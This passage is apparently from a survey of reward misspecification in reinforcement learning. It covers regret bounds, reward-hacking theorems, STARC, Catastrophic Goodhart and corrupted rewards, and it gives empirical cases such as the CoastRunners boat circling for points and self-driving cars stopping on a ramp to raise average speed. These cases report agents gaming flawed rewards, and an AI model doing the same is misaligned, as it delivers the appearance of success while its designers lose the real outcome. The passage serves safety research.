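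Li and colleagues propose limiting how far any reward can lie from the middle of its group before normalising. With a limit of 5, a reward of a million would count as about 5, and a difference of 1 among the other answers would still be worth roughly 0.5 after normalising. They report better results than with a standard variant of GRPO on mathematics, summaries and using software tools. But their method treats an extreme reward as a likely mistake, so it has the same fault as clipping if the designer meant the million.

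### Experiments on the scale of rewards

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so any effect it has on an agent's performance must come from the learning process.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested reward rescaling on DDPG, a method for controlling continuous movements such as those of a robot's joints. They used two simulated robots, one running and one hopping, with five training runs per setting. On the running robot, the agent failed to learn when they multiplied the rewards by less than 0.01. Multipliers of 1 or 10 often worked well, but the results were inconsistent between tasks. Earlier researchers had often used 0.1, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found no benefit from rescaling.

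Reward scale was still a problem nearly a decade later. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) multiplied the rewards in a simple catching game by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, with 12 runs per setting. On Luo's scale, random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, a standard method called A2C scored 0.002, and A2C with PopArt scored 0.996. With rewards multiplied by 0.001, both scored close to 0. Disco103, a newer method whose update rule was itself learned by machine, scored at least 0.8 over the whole range. Disco103 carries a memory of its training from one update to the next, and when Luo repeatedly erased this memory, it succeeded only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. In a longer version of the game, it succeeded over only a thousandfold range even with its memory intact.

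Scaling down rewards had mixed results in two studies of a different task. In *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent adjusts the settings of a search algorithm while it runs, and the agent's rewards vary more on larger problems. Dividing the rewards by the problem size raised the rate at which training found good policies from 0.05 to 0.29 for problems of size 100, but the advantage faded on larger ones. The follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), instead subtracted an adaptive constant from the rewards and found no clear benefit from also dividing them by the problem size.

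None of these experiments includes a single huge reward among small ones, which is a harder case. Dividing by a constant fixes rewards that are all too large by the same factor, but if one reward is a million and the others are about 1, dividing by a million shrinks the others to about a millionth. Luo's result for a multiplier of 0.001 suggests that some standard methods would then learn nothing from the smaller rewards.

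Large penalties can also slow learning when they are frequent. *Return-based Scaling* describes an Atari game that gives a large negative reward at every step. Networks usually start with predictions near 0, and in this game the average prediction can take 500 million frames of play to become accurate. Correcting for this offset from zero from the beginning of training made the agent improve sooner.

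### Penalties that stop the agent from exploring

A penalty that works for a trained agent may be far too large for an untrained one. Suppose each attempt at a task gives a reward of 10 and each accident a penalty of 1,000. A trained agent that has an accident once in 1,000 attempts averages 10 − 1 = 9 per attempt. An untrained agent that has an accident once in ten attempts averages 10 − 100 = −90, while doing nothing gives 0. If the agent learns to do nothing before it learns to avoid accidents, it never gets the practice it needs to make attempts worthwhile. Learning therefore in effect sets a maximum for the penalty, which may be lower than the minimum given by the earlier bounds.

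The simulations in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* produced this kind of freezing. The simulated model was right 90 per cent of the time on one type of question and 20 per cent on the other. The best policy was to answer in 46.9 per cent of cases, but after training with a penalty for errors, the model never answered. Once the model abstains in every response in a group, the rewards are all equal and it has nothing to learn from. Another design, in which the model did not choose directly whether to abstain, achieved 97 per cent of the possible benefit.

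A milder version of this occurs with flying robots. The agent in *Sample Efficient Learning of Path Following and Obstacle Avoidance Behavior for Quadrotors* (2019) learned from example flights and received a penalty for straying from them.

| Weight of the penalty | Error in training | Error in new tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.75 m | 1.99 m |
| 10 | 1.38 m | 0.84 m |
| 25 | 1.02 m | 2.55 m |

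With a weight of 25, the drone followed the examples most closely but did worst in the new tests, because it had trained too little away from the example paths. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) likewise found that simulated pedestrians reached their destinations most reliably with an intermediate collision penalty, about 0.05.

In other tasks, such as the lava grid of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, an excessive penalty only slows learning. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) trained agents to explore a small grid as evenly as possible while obeying a safety limit, with ten runs per setting. Once the penalty was large enough to enforce the limit, increasing it further mainly slowed learning and barely changed the final behaviour. A designer who has time for longer training can therefore set the penalty higher than necessary in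 small tasks like these, as long as the agent keeps exploring.

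## How far does an error in the reward carry into the best policy?

An agent that learned perfectly would avoid problems with rounding, rescaling and rare penalties, but it would still act on any errors in its reward. Regret measures the effect of those errors as the true return the agent loses by following the proxy's best policy instead of the best policy for the true reward.

### A bound for small errors

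Suppose the proxy reward is within ε of the true reward at every step. The first step then contributes an error of at most ε to a policy's return, the second at most γε, the third at most γ²ε, and so on. The error in the return is at most

ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ).

In the worst case, the proxy overrates a poor policy by this amount and underrates the best policy by the same amount. The poor policy can then come out on top only if its true return is within

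2ε/(1 − γ)

of the best. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) states this bound as a lemma. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the agent loses at most 20 out of a possible 100.

In some tasks, the loss comes close to the bound. Suppose a robot chooses once between two machines and then works at the chosen one forever. The true rewards are 0.6 per step for the first machine and 0.41 for the second, but the proxy gives 0.5 and 0.51. The robot picks the second machine and loses 0.19 per step, or 19 in total.

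If the best policy leads every other deterministic policy by more than 2ε/(1 − γ), the proxy still ranks it first and the regret is zero. In a finite task with a single best policy, this lead is always positive, so a small enough error doesn't change the best policy and the reward doesn't need to be exactly correct. But the designer rarely knows how large the lead is, just as they rarely know δ, the smallest difference in safety.

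### Loops and gambles

The bound depends on the largest error at any step, which is a poor predictor of regret. If a designer multiplies rewards between 0 and 1 by a million, the error can reach 999,999 per step and the bound is about 200 million. The regret is still zero, because scaling leaves the order of policies unchanged.

A tiny error in the reward can do harm if the agent can collect it repeatedly. Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 5 or go round a loop worth nothing, and the proxy mistakenly gives 0.1 for each step in the loop. With γ = 0.99, looping forever appears to be worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so the robot never goes to the goal and loses 5. If the robot could collect the mistaken reward only once, even an error of 4 would do no harm, because the goal would still be worth more.

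A higher discount factor increases the effect of repeated errors. With γ = 0.999, a mistaken reward of 0.006 per step is enough to outweigh a goal worth 5. In the button example, raising γ helped the agent wait for distant rewards, but it would also make the agent more sensitive to small repeated errors.

A more exact bound takes into account where the errors lie. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the visit count, which is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The regret is therefore at most the sum of

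(visits by the truly best policy − visits by the proxy's best policy) × (true reward − proxy reward).

In the loop example, the robot makes 100 discounted visits to the loop, where the error is 0.1, so this bound is 10 instead of 20. Errors cancel wherever the two policies take the agent equally often. Using a penalty of a million in place of a billion is an error of 999 million, but it adds nothing to the bound if both policies have the same risk of disaster.

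Size errors matter when outcomes depend on chance, as in the staircase example. Suppose one reward function gives three outcomes the values 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 0, 1 and 100. Both rank the outcomes in the same order. Now let the agent choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 90 per cent chance of the worst. The certain outcome is worth 1 under both rewards, but the gamble is worth 0.2 under the first and 10 under the second. The size error over outcomes therefore causes an order error over policies. The two rewards lead to different choices whenever the gamble's chance of the best outcome is between 1 and 50 per cent.

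### Proxies that never rank two policies wrongly

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy can be simpler than the true reward without ever reversing the order of two policies. They call two rewards hackable if some policy is better than another under the first reward but worse under the second, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy may give two policies equal value when the true reward does not, so this standard is slightly looser than ranking all policies in the same order.

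Their main theorem shows that the looser standard is no easier to meet if the agent may choose actions at random with any probabilities. Leaving aside rewards that give every policy the same return, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. The theorem holds in every finite MDP, even if one considers only policies close to the best or only policies that are almost deterministic.

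The reason is that if each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, expected return rises evenly across the space, like the height of a sloping plane. Two rewards whose planes slope in exactly the same direction rank all policies alike. If the directions differ at all, some change in policy raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. An agent with enough freedom to vary its action probabilities can always make such a change.

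The result changes if the agent picks from a finite list, such as the deterministic policies. One can move the proxy gradually away from the true reward until the first pair of policies is about to swap order. At that point the proxy ranks the pair as equal and ranks no pair in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues claimed that this gives a useful proxy for any list with at least two different policies. The claim fails when there are exactly two, because a proxy that ranks them equally makes no distinctions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected theorem, which requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. For agents that plan with an imperfect learned model of their surroundings, it finds a similar impossibility result but no matching guarantee for finite lists.

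A reward can be simplified only within narrow limits, as the example of a cleaning robot shows. Suppose the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable, because cleaning any two rooms earns more true reward than cleaning any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

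Even so, a robot that can clean all three rooms will do so under either reward. The error matters only if the robot has to choose between rooms, for example because its battery lasts long enough for either the kitchen or the other two. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They suggest counting only misranked pairs of policies whose true returns differ by more than some margin. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward at every step, the basic bound shows that the true returns of a misranked pair differ by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which can serve as that margin.

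This weakens one of their conclusions, that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim that they are hackable, but whether they can be safely optimized depends on how much true return the misranked policies would lose.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

To predict that loss, we would like a distance between rewards that is small exactly when optimizing one instead of the other loses little. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, doesn't have this property. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among three outcomes with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

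| Proxy reward | Effect on the order of policies | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 100, 200 | None | 221 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 100 | Misranks some gambles | 98 | 0.25 |
| 2, 1, 0 | Reverses everything | 2.8 | 1 |

The ordinary distance puts the three proxies in exactly the wrong order. The last column uses a measure from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, whose title stands for "standardised reward comparison". The calculation has three steps:

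- Remove differences that can't affect the order of policies, namely potential-based shaping and any shift of reward between the possible results of an action that keeps its average the same.
- Divide each reward by its overall size, which removes differences of scale.
- Measure the ordinary distance between the results.

In this example the agent has only one state, so shaping can only add a constant. Subtracting the average turns 0, 1 and 2 into −1, 0 and 1, and dividing by the Euclidean norm gives −0.71, 0 and 0.71. The same steps turn 0, 1 and 100 into −0.41, −0.40 and 0.82. The table gives half the Euclidean distance between these lists, so that 1 means opposite rewards.

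Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the true return an agent can lose by following a proxy reward. If the agent moves from one policy to another that the proxy ranks at least as high, its loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the range of true returns. For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same product. The constants depend on the task. Any other distance that gives both bounds can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

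Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, measured only for the best policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance that ignores how the environment responds to actions. The STARC distance is harder to estimate in a large task. With a simulated robot arm, random sampling gave an estimate of about 0.9 for the distance between a reward and a harmlessly shaped version of it. The true distance is 0, on a scale where 2 means opposite. The estimates still ranked the four altered rewards as expected.

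STARC's guarantee covers every pair of policies, not only the best ones, so two rewards can be some distance apart and still have the same best policy. For example, giving three outcomes rewards of 0, 1 and 2 is 0.25 away from giving them 0, 1 and 100, but an agent that can get the best outcome for certain chooses it under both.

The guarantee also measures losses relative to the range of true returns, which matters when penalties are very large. Suppose the possible outcomes are a disaster, nothing and a gain of 1, and the true penalty for the disaster is a billion. A proxy reward with a penalty of a million is only about 0.0000004 away from the true reward by STARC's measure. But an agent trained on the proxy will accept a 1 in 2 million risk of disaster for a gain of 1, which is a true average loss of about 500. The guarantee treats that loss as tiny because the range of returns is about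 a billion, even though it is about 500 times the gain.

### Accurate on average, wrong where it counts

Designers usually measure a learned reward's average error on test data, not its largest error. Suppose a reward model is correct except in one state, which it scores at 1 although the true reward is 0. If ordinary behaviour spends 1 step in 10,000 there, the average error is 0.0001. An agent that maximises the learned reward will stay in that state forever if it can. With γ = 0.99, its return is 100 under the reward model but 0 under the true reward, while ordinary behaviour earning 0.5 per step has a true return of 50.

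*STARC* gives the general reason. A test set can show only that a reward is accurate for the behaviour in the data, and optimising the reward changes the behaviour. One can work out how much accuracy a guarantee would need. If every possible step makes up at least a share d of the data, an average error of e allows an error of e/d at a single step, and the regret bound becomes

2e/(d(1 − γ)).

With e and d both at 0.0001, this bound is 200, which is more than the agent could lose. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the average error would have to be below 0.000005. If some possible step never occurs in the data, no average error is low enough to guarantee this.

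A simpler method, best-of-N, has a language model write N answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves an upper bound on this method's regret that also grows with the reward model's largest error. If 1 answer in 10,000 gets a falsely high score that beats all others, the method picks such an answer about once in 2,500 attempts when N is 4, and 63 per cent of the time when N is 10,000.

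Reducing the largest error in the reward would help, but no method can remove the regret entirely. For one-step choices, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that if the learner's reward model can be wrong by up to ε, the learner has regret of order ε for some true reward. In that worst case, sparse data do not multiply ε's contribution to the regret.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this problem into their definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward, and define hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one based on misranked pairs, because theirs ignores harmless disagreements. A high correlation guarantees little about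 the result of optimising the proxy. In the example with one false state, the correlation is above 0.999 if the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3.

The definition suggests keeping the agent near the behaviour for which the correlation holds. If the agent could spend no more than ten times as many steps in the false state as the base policy does, it would spend at most 1 step in 1,000 there. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the agent against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one, so that a good score under a single proxy is not enough.

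### Rare, very large false rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on a reward model's scores. Engineers commonly add a penalty to limit how far this training changes the language model's behaviour. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how much the new probabilities of answers differ from the original ones.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection can fail if the proxy contains rare, very large false rewards. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how quickly large scores become rare under the original model. The scores are heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function as t grows.

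Suppose training raises the probability of answers that score above t from q to 10/t. This adds about 10 or more to the average score, whatever t is. The KL divergence is roughly (10/t) × ln((10/t)/q).

| Original chance of a score above t | KL divergence at t = 1,000 | KL divergence at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 0.09 | 0.0002 |
| e^(−√t) (heavy tail) | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| e^(−t) (borderline) | 10 | 10 |

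With a heavy tail, the KL divergence required shrinks towards zero as t grows. Training can therefore raise the average proxy reward by any amount while barely changing the model's behaviour. If the huge scores come from errors, the true reward barely changes. With a lighter tail, the required divergence does not shrink to zero, so keeping the KL divergence small limits the gain in average proxy reward.

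Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit. They note that real reward models seem to violate independence. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and distinguishes several strengths of Goodhart's law.

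The theorem about heavy tails proves that harmful policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training the proxy reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together. They also looked for heavy tails in existing reward models. On 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, the Starling reward model's scores looked roughly like a bell curve, which has light tails. On random text the result was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found examples, but they were so improbable that producing one 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02. These tests give no sign of the failure in those models, but they provide little evidence about rewards from other sources.

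One remedy is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes making very rare answers common more heavily. For the e^(−√t) tail in the table, the order-2 penalty is about 22 at t = 1,000 and 977 at t = 1,000,000. The paper proves that with a fixed limit on Rényi divergence, the average proxy reward cannot grow without bound if the tail falls at least as fast as some function of the same kind as e^(−√t). This does not cover tails such as 1/t². The limit also applies only to the proxy reward, so it does not ensure that the true reward improves.

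Kwa and colleagues point to another remedy, a reward with an upper limit. This rules out a very large positive reward for an outcome of overriding importance. If pressing the right button gives a reward of a million, the agent has a reason to look for any state that wrongly gives the same reward. But the theorem concerns only unusually high scores, so a designer can cap positive rewards at 1 and still subtract a million for a patient's death. The cap doesn't help if the proxy fails to record some deaths, since the agent then gains by moving towards cases the penalty doesn't cover.

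### When the agent can't tell which rewards are false

An agent that knew some rewards were false might try to correct for them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study this possibility in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and the agent sees only the observed one. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

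Without any assumption about which readings may be false, no agent can do well in every case. The shower reading may be false and baking cakes truly good, or the shower may be good and the cake reading false. The agent gets the same readings in both cases, so it must behave the same way, and behavior that succeeds in one case fails in the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible regret.

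The paper then considers an easier problem, in which the agent can reach every state and stay there, most states have high true reward, and only a few reward readings are false. In the proof, two false readings are enough to cause almost the largest possible regret, both for an agent that maximises the observed reward and for one that treats it only as evidence about the true reward. The second agent still prefers some particular reading, and in one of the possible worlds that reading is false.

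This does not contradict the basic bound, since ε is 1 if even one state's reward reads 1 instead of 0. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that every error is small, but rejected the assumption because all their examples violate it.

They propose two solutions. One is to give the agent information about states other than the one it is in, such as a person's careful evaluation, so that the reward observed in a state is no longer the only evidence of that state's value. The other, quantilisation, makes the agent choose at random among options with high observed rewards instead of taking the highest. If 1,000 states show a high reward and 10 of those rewards are false, a random choice picks a false one 1 per cent of the time. An agent that takes the highest reward picks a false one every time if the highest is false. Quantilisation works only when true high rewards greatly outnumber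 false ones, so it would be of little use in a task with one infinitely valuable goal.

More recent theoretical papers examine how much a designer would have to specify to rule out such failures. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that hacking persists under any finite evaluation system, and recommends evaluating high-risk aspects more widely instead of trying to eliminate hacking. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set a lower limit on how much information a safe reward must contain. They assume a very capable agent that picks the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be reachable, so the reward has to identify a safe one for every contingency.

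In Marklund and colleagues' simplest model, suppose that 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe, that each outcome has a 1 in a billion chance of being within reach, and that the agent should end up safe at least half the time. The reward then needs about 4 bits of information for each of a billion contingencies, or half a gigabyte in total. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes. But their bound counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. Picking one out would take a terabyte only if the share of safe outcomes were a decimal with trillions of zeros after the point.

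The bound also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. That seems less plausible for a broad group such as "nobody is hurt", because an agent can usually reach at least one outcome in it. If one such group is nearly always within reach, the factor of a billion shrinks to about 1.

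They prove a more encouraging result for limited optimisation. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy makes the agent do better than an uninformed policy, as long as a strong enough KL penalty limits the optimisation. Their proof covers finitely many policies and outcomes, so it avoids the unlimited false rewards that make the KL penalty fail in the work of Kwa and colleagues.

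### Inferring the reward from behaviour

A designer who can't write down the reward may try to infer it from what people do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This requires a model of how people act on their preferences, for example that they choose better actions more often. An error in that model leads to an error in the inferred reward.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a very small error in the model used for inverse reinforcement learning can allow a large error in the inferred reward. In one theorem, if the method assumes a discount factor that is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one by the STARC measure, which is about as far as an unrelated reward.

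Potential-based shaping explains why. Suppose a person discounts at 0.99 and the method assumes 0.98. The method could add a potential of 1,000 to the kitchen, because under its own assumption this has no effect on behaviour. Each step spent in the kitchen then adds 0.98 × 1,000 − 1,000 = −20 to the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the added amount would have to be −10 to leave behaviour unchanged. An agent that later plans with 0.99 therefore receives an unintended penalty of 10 for every step in the kitchen, and a larger potential would make the penalty larger. The same thing happens if the method's transition probabilities are slightly wrong.

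Another theorem concerns small differences in observed behaviour. Someone who slightly prefers tea might choose it 50.025 per cent of the time, while someone who slightly prefers coffee might choose tea 49.975 per cent of the time. An observer would need about 16 million choices to tell either of them reliably from a person with no preference. STARC ignores the strength of a preference, so it treats these two as opposites. But a person who is almost indifferent loses very little by getting the wrong drink, so this result is less alarming than the one about discounting.

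Some errors in the model are harmless. If the method misjudges how random people's choices are, it gets the scale of the reward wrong but still ranks policies correctly. Skalse and Abate also note that restricting the rewards the method may infer could avoid some of their negative results. A rule against large potentials would exclude the kitchen example, but the designer would have to be sure it didn't also exclude the true reward.

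Learning the model of behaviour along with the reward is difficult because behaviour alone generally cannot determine both. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof of this by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. The 2025 paper's method learns from examples how behaviour relates to rewards.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more favourable result: a reward learned from an imperfect expert works as well in new surroundings as the expert's own behaviour would, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. The proof assumes that some reward close to the true one fully explains what the expert does. Skalse and Abate's theorems show that this is a strong assumption, because almost correct behaviour can fit a reward far from the true one.

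## What have experiments in games and control tasks found?

Theorems give an upper limit on the harm a reward error can do. To measure the actual harm, researchers write two reward functions for the same simulated task, train an agent on one and score it on the other. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) used this design in small grid tasks. In tasks where the two rewards differed, two standard learning agents did well on the one they were trained on but badly on the hidden one. This was expected, because neither agent had a mechanism for handling the difference.

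### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

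As a made-up example, suppose each target is worth 10 points and the three in the lagoon reappear every 10 seconds. A boat that finishes the race in 100 seconds and hits 25 targets along the way earns 250 points. A boat that circles the lagoon earns 300 points in the same time and can then keep scoring.

A large reward for finishing could correct this if the game has a time limit. In a 10-minute run, circling earns 1,800 points, so any bonus above 1,550 makes racing the better policy. Without a time limit or discounting, no finite bonus is enough. The agent would also have to reach the finish during training to learn that the bonus exists.

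DeepMind (2020) uses the same game as an example of shaping rewards that can change the best policy because they are not potential-based. Without discounting, a potential-based reward for progress would add up to zero over a full circle.

The game's score contains an order error because endless circling scores higher than finishing the race. This is one agent in one game, so it shows that the failure can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

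### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine deliberately flawed proxies for the true reward in four simulations: traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for diabetes. Each proxy either gave the right quantities the wrong weights, measured the wrong concept, or measured the right thing over too narrow a scope. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and checked whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

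| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | Weight | No | No |
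| COVID-19 | No political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting instead of the game score | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, and the other flaws in four out of five. A wrong weight is a size error in one part of the reward, but it can cause an order error when outcomes involve a trade-off. Suppose one way of driving takes 20 minutes with 2 sharp accelerations, and another takes 18 minutes with 6. If each acceleration is as bad as a minute of delay, the true penalties are 22 and 24. A proxy that counts an acceleration as a tenth of a minute gives 20.2 and 18.6, which reverses the order. If the faster drive had only 3 accelerations, it would rank first under both rewards.

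The wrong concepts and the narrow scope produced order errors in the cases that did harm. But leaving out political cost also gives it a wrong weight, zero, so the kinds of error differ partly in degree.

The table's count of one in four is also less certain than it looks. In Riverraid, underweighting smooth movement did no harm as the networks grew, but it lowered the true reward when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer. They later compared the true rewards of a set of traffic policies and judged some of the policies to be problematic. These included 7 of the 10 policies for one proxy with wrong weights and 9 of the 12 for the other, although one of these proxies is listed as harmless in the table.

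The clearest abrupt change occurred in a task where cars join a highway from a ramp. The proxy rewarded high average speed, while the true goal was a short average commute. Smaller networks learned to merge the self-driving cars into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the self-driving cars on the ramp so the other cars didn't have to slow down.

For example, suppose 20 cars travel 1,800 metres. If the last car merges, all of them drive at 18 metres per second and take 100 seconds. If it stays stopped on the ramp, the other 19 drive at 20 metres per second and take 90 seconds. The average speed rises from 18 to 19 metres per second, even with the stopped car counted as zero. But if the last car needs 1,000 seconds to get through, the average commute rises from 100 to about 136 seconds. A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own share, but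 it can raise the average commute without limit.

In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both infections and average restrictions low. The larger network did badly on the true reward because strict rules are politically unpopular when hospitals are still empty, and the proxy reward left that out.

Whether the larger network did harm in the insulin task depends on whose goal counts as the true reward. The larger network reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the cost to a patient with little money, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. At these prices, 100 extra units save money only if they make a visit at least 2.4 percentage points less likely. A patient who cared only about health would prefer the larger network.

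More capable agents did not always do worse. In Riverraid, larger networks trained with a reward for surviving without shooting steered better, so they survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the game score. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

Capabilities other than network size also affected the true reward. When the cars could control their acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More COVID-19 testing, which gave the agent better information, tended to lower the true reward slightly.

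Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would have missed most of these problems. Over 30 runs per agent, the two usually had a strong positive correlation, even when the true reward later fell. The correlation was negative only for the proxy that used average speed in place of commute time. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network. Each of their three detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60 per cent of the time on at least one task, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

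### How often does harder optimisation backfire?

Pan and colleagues chose proxies that they expected to be flawed, so five failures out of nine is weak evidence of how often flawed rewards do harm. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used random rewards instead, in tasks that included grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and random MDPs with up to 512 states. For each task they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing in more and more of the other. They gradually increased how strictly the agent maximised the proxy, from random behaviour up to the proxy's best policy. They calculated the policies with a standard planning algorithm, so slow or unstable learning could not affect the results.

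The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, counting every fall, however small. In the remaining cases, the true return was highest when the agent maximised the proxy completely, but that return may still have been well below the best possible.

To explain the falls, Karwowski and colleagues plot policies by their visit counts, as in the proof about unhackable rewards. The possible policies fill a region with flat walls. The agent moves in the direction in which the proxy return rises fastest. The true return rises too, as long as this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one in which the true return rises fastest. When the agent reaches a wall, it has to turn and move along it, which may lower the true return.

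A simplified example is a robot that cleans a share x of the floor, up to 1, and uses an amount y of polish, up to 3. The proxy return is x + y, but polish is slightly harmful, so the true return is x − 0.2y.

- At first the robot increases x and y equally. When both reach 1, the true return has risen from 0 to 0.8.
- The floor is now clean, so the robot can only use more polish. By the time y reaches 3, the proxy return has doubled from 2 to 4, but the true return has fallen to 0.4.

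The reward was wrong from the start, but the robot's progress on the floor hid the error. This also explains why falls are rarer when the proxy is close to the true reward and become more likely as optimisation continues.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer has to know an upper limit θ on the angle between the two reward directions, which is 0 degrees for identical rankings and 180 degrees for opposite ones. The agent stops as soon as

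gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin(θ) × steepest possible gain.

In the example, the steepest gain is about 1.41 per unit of distance, and along the wall the gain drops to 1. The angle is about 56 degrees, so the threshold is 0.83 × 1.41, or about 1.18. The robot stops at the wall with a true return of 0.8, compared with the best possible return of 1, with no polish at all. If the designer wrongly believed that the angle was at most 40 degrees, the threshold would be 0.91, and the robot would continue until its true return was 0.4.

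Stopping early can also reduce the true return. Suppose polish were slightly useful, so that the true return were x + 0.2y, and the designer still allowed for an angle of 56 degrees. The robot would stop at 1.2 when it could have reached 1.6.

The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the task's type and size. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. In large tasks the designer would have to estimate the visit counts, which may require a lot of resources and give inaccurate results.

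### Rewards written by experts

Random rewards don't contain the mistakes that people typically make. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for a small game. All but one of the participants were students.

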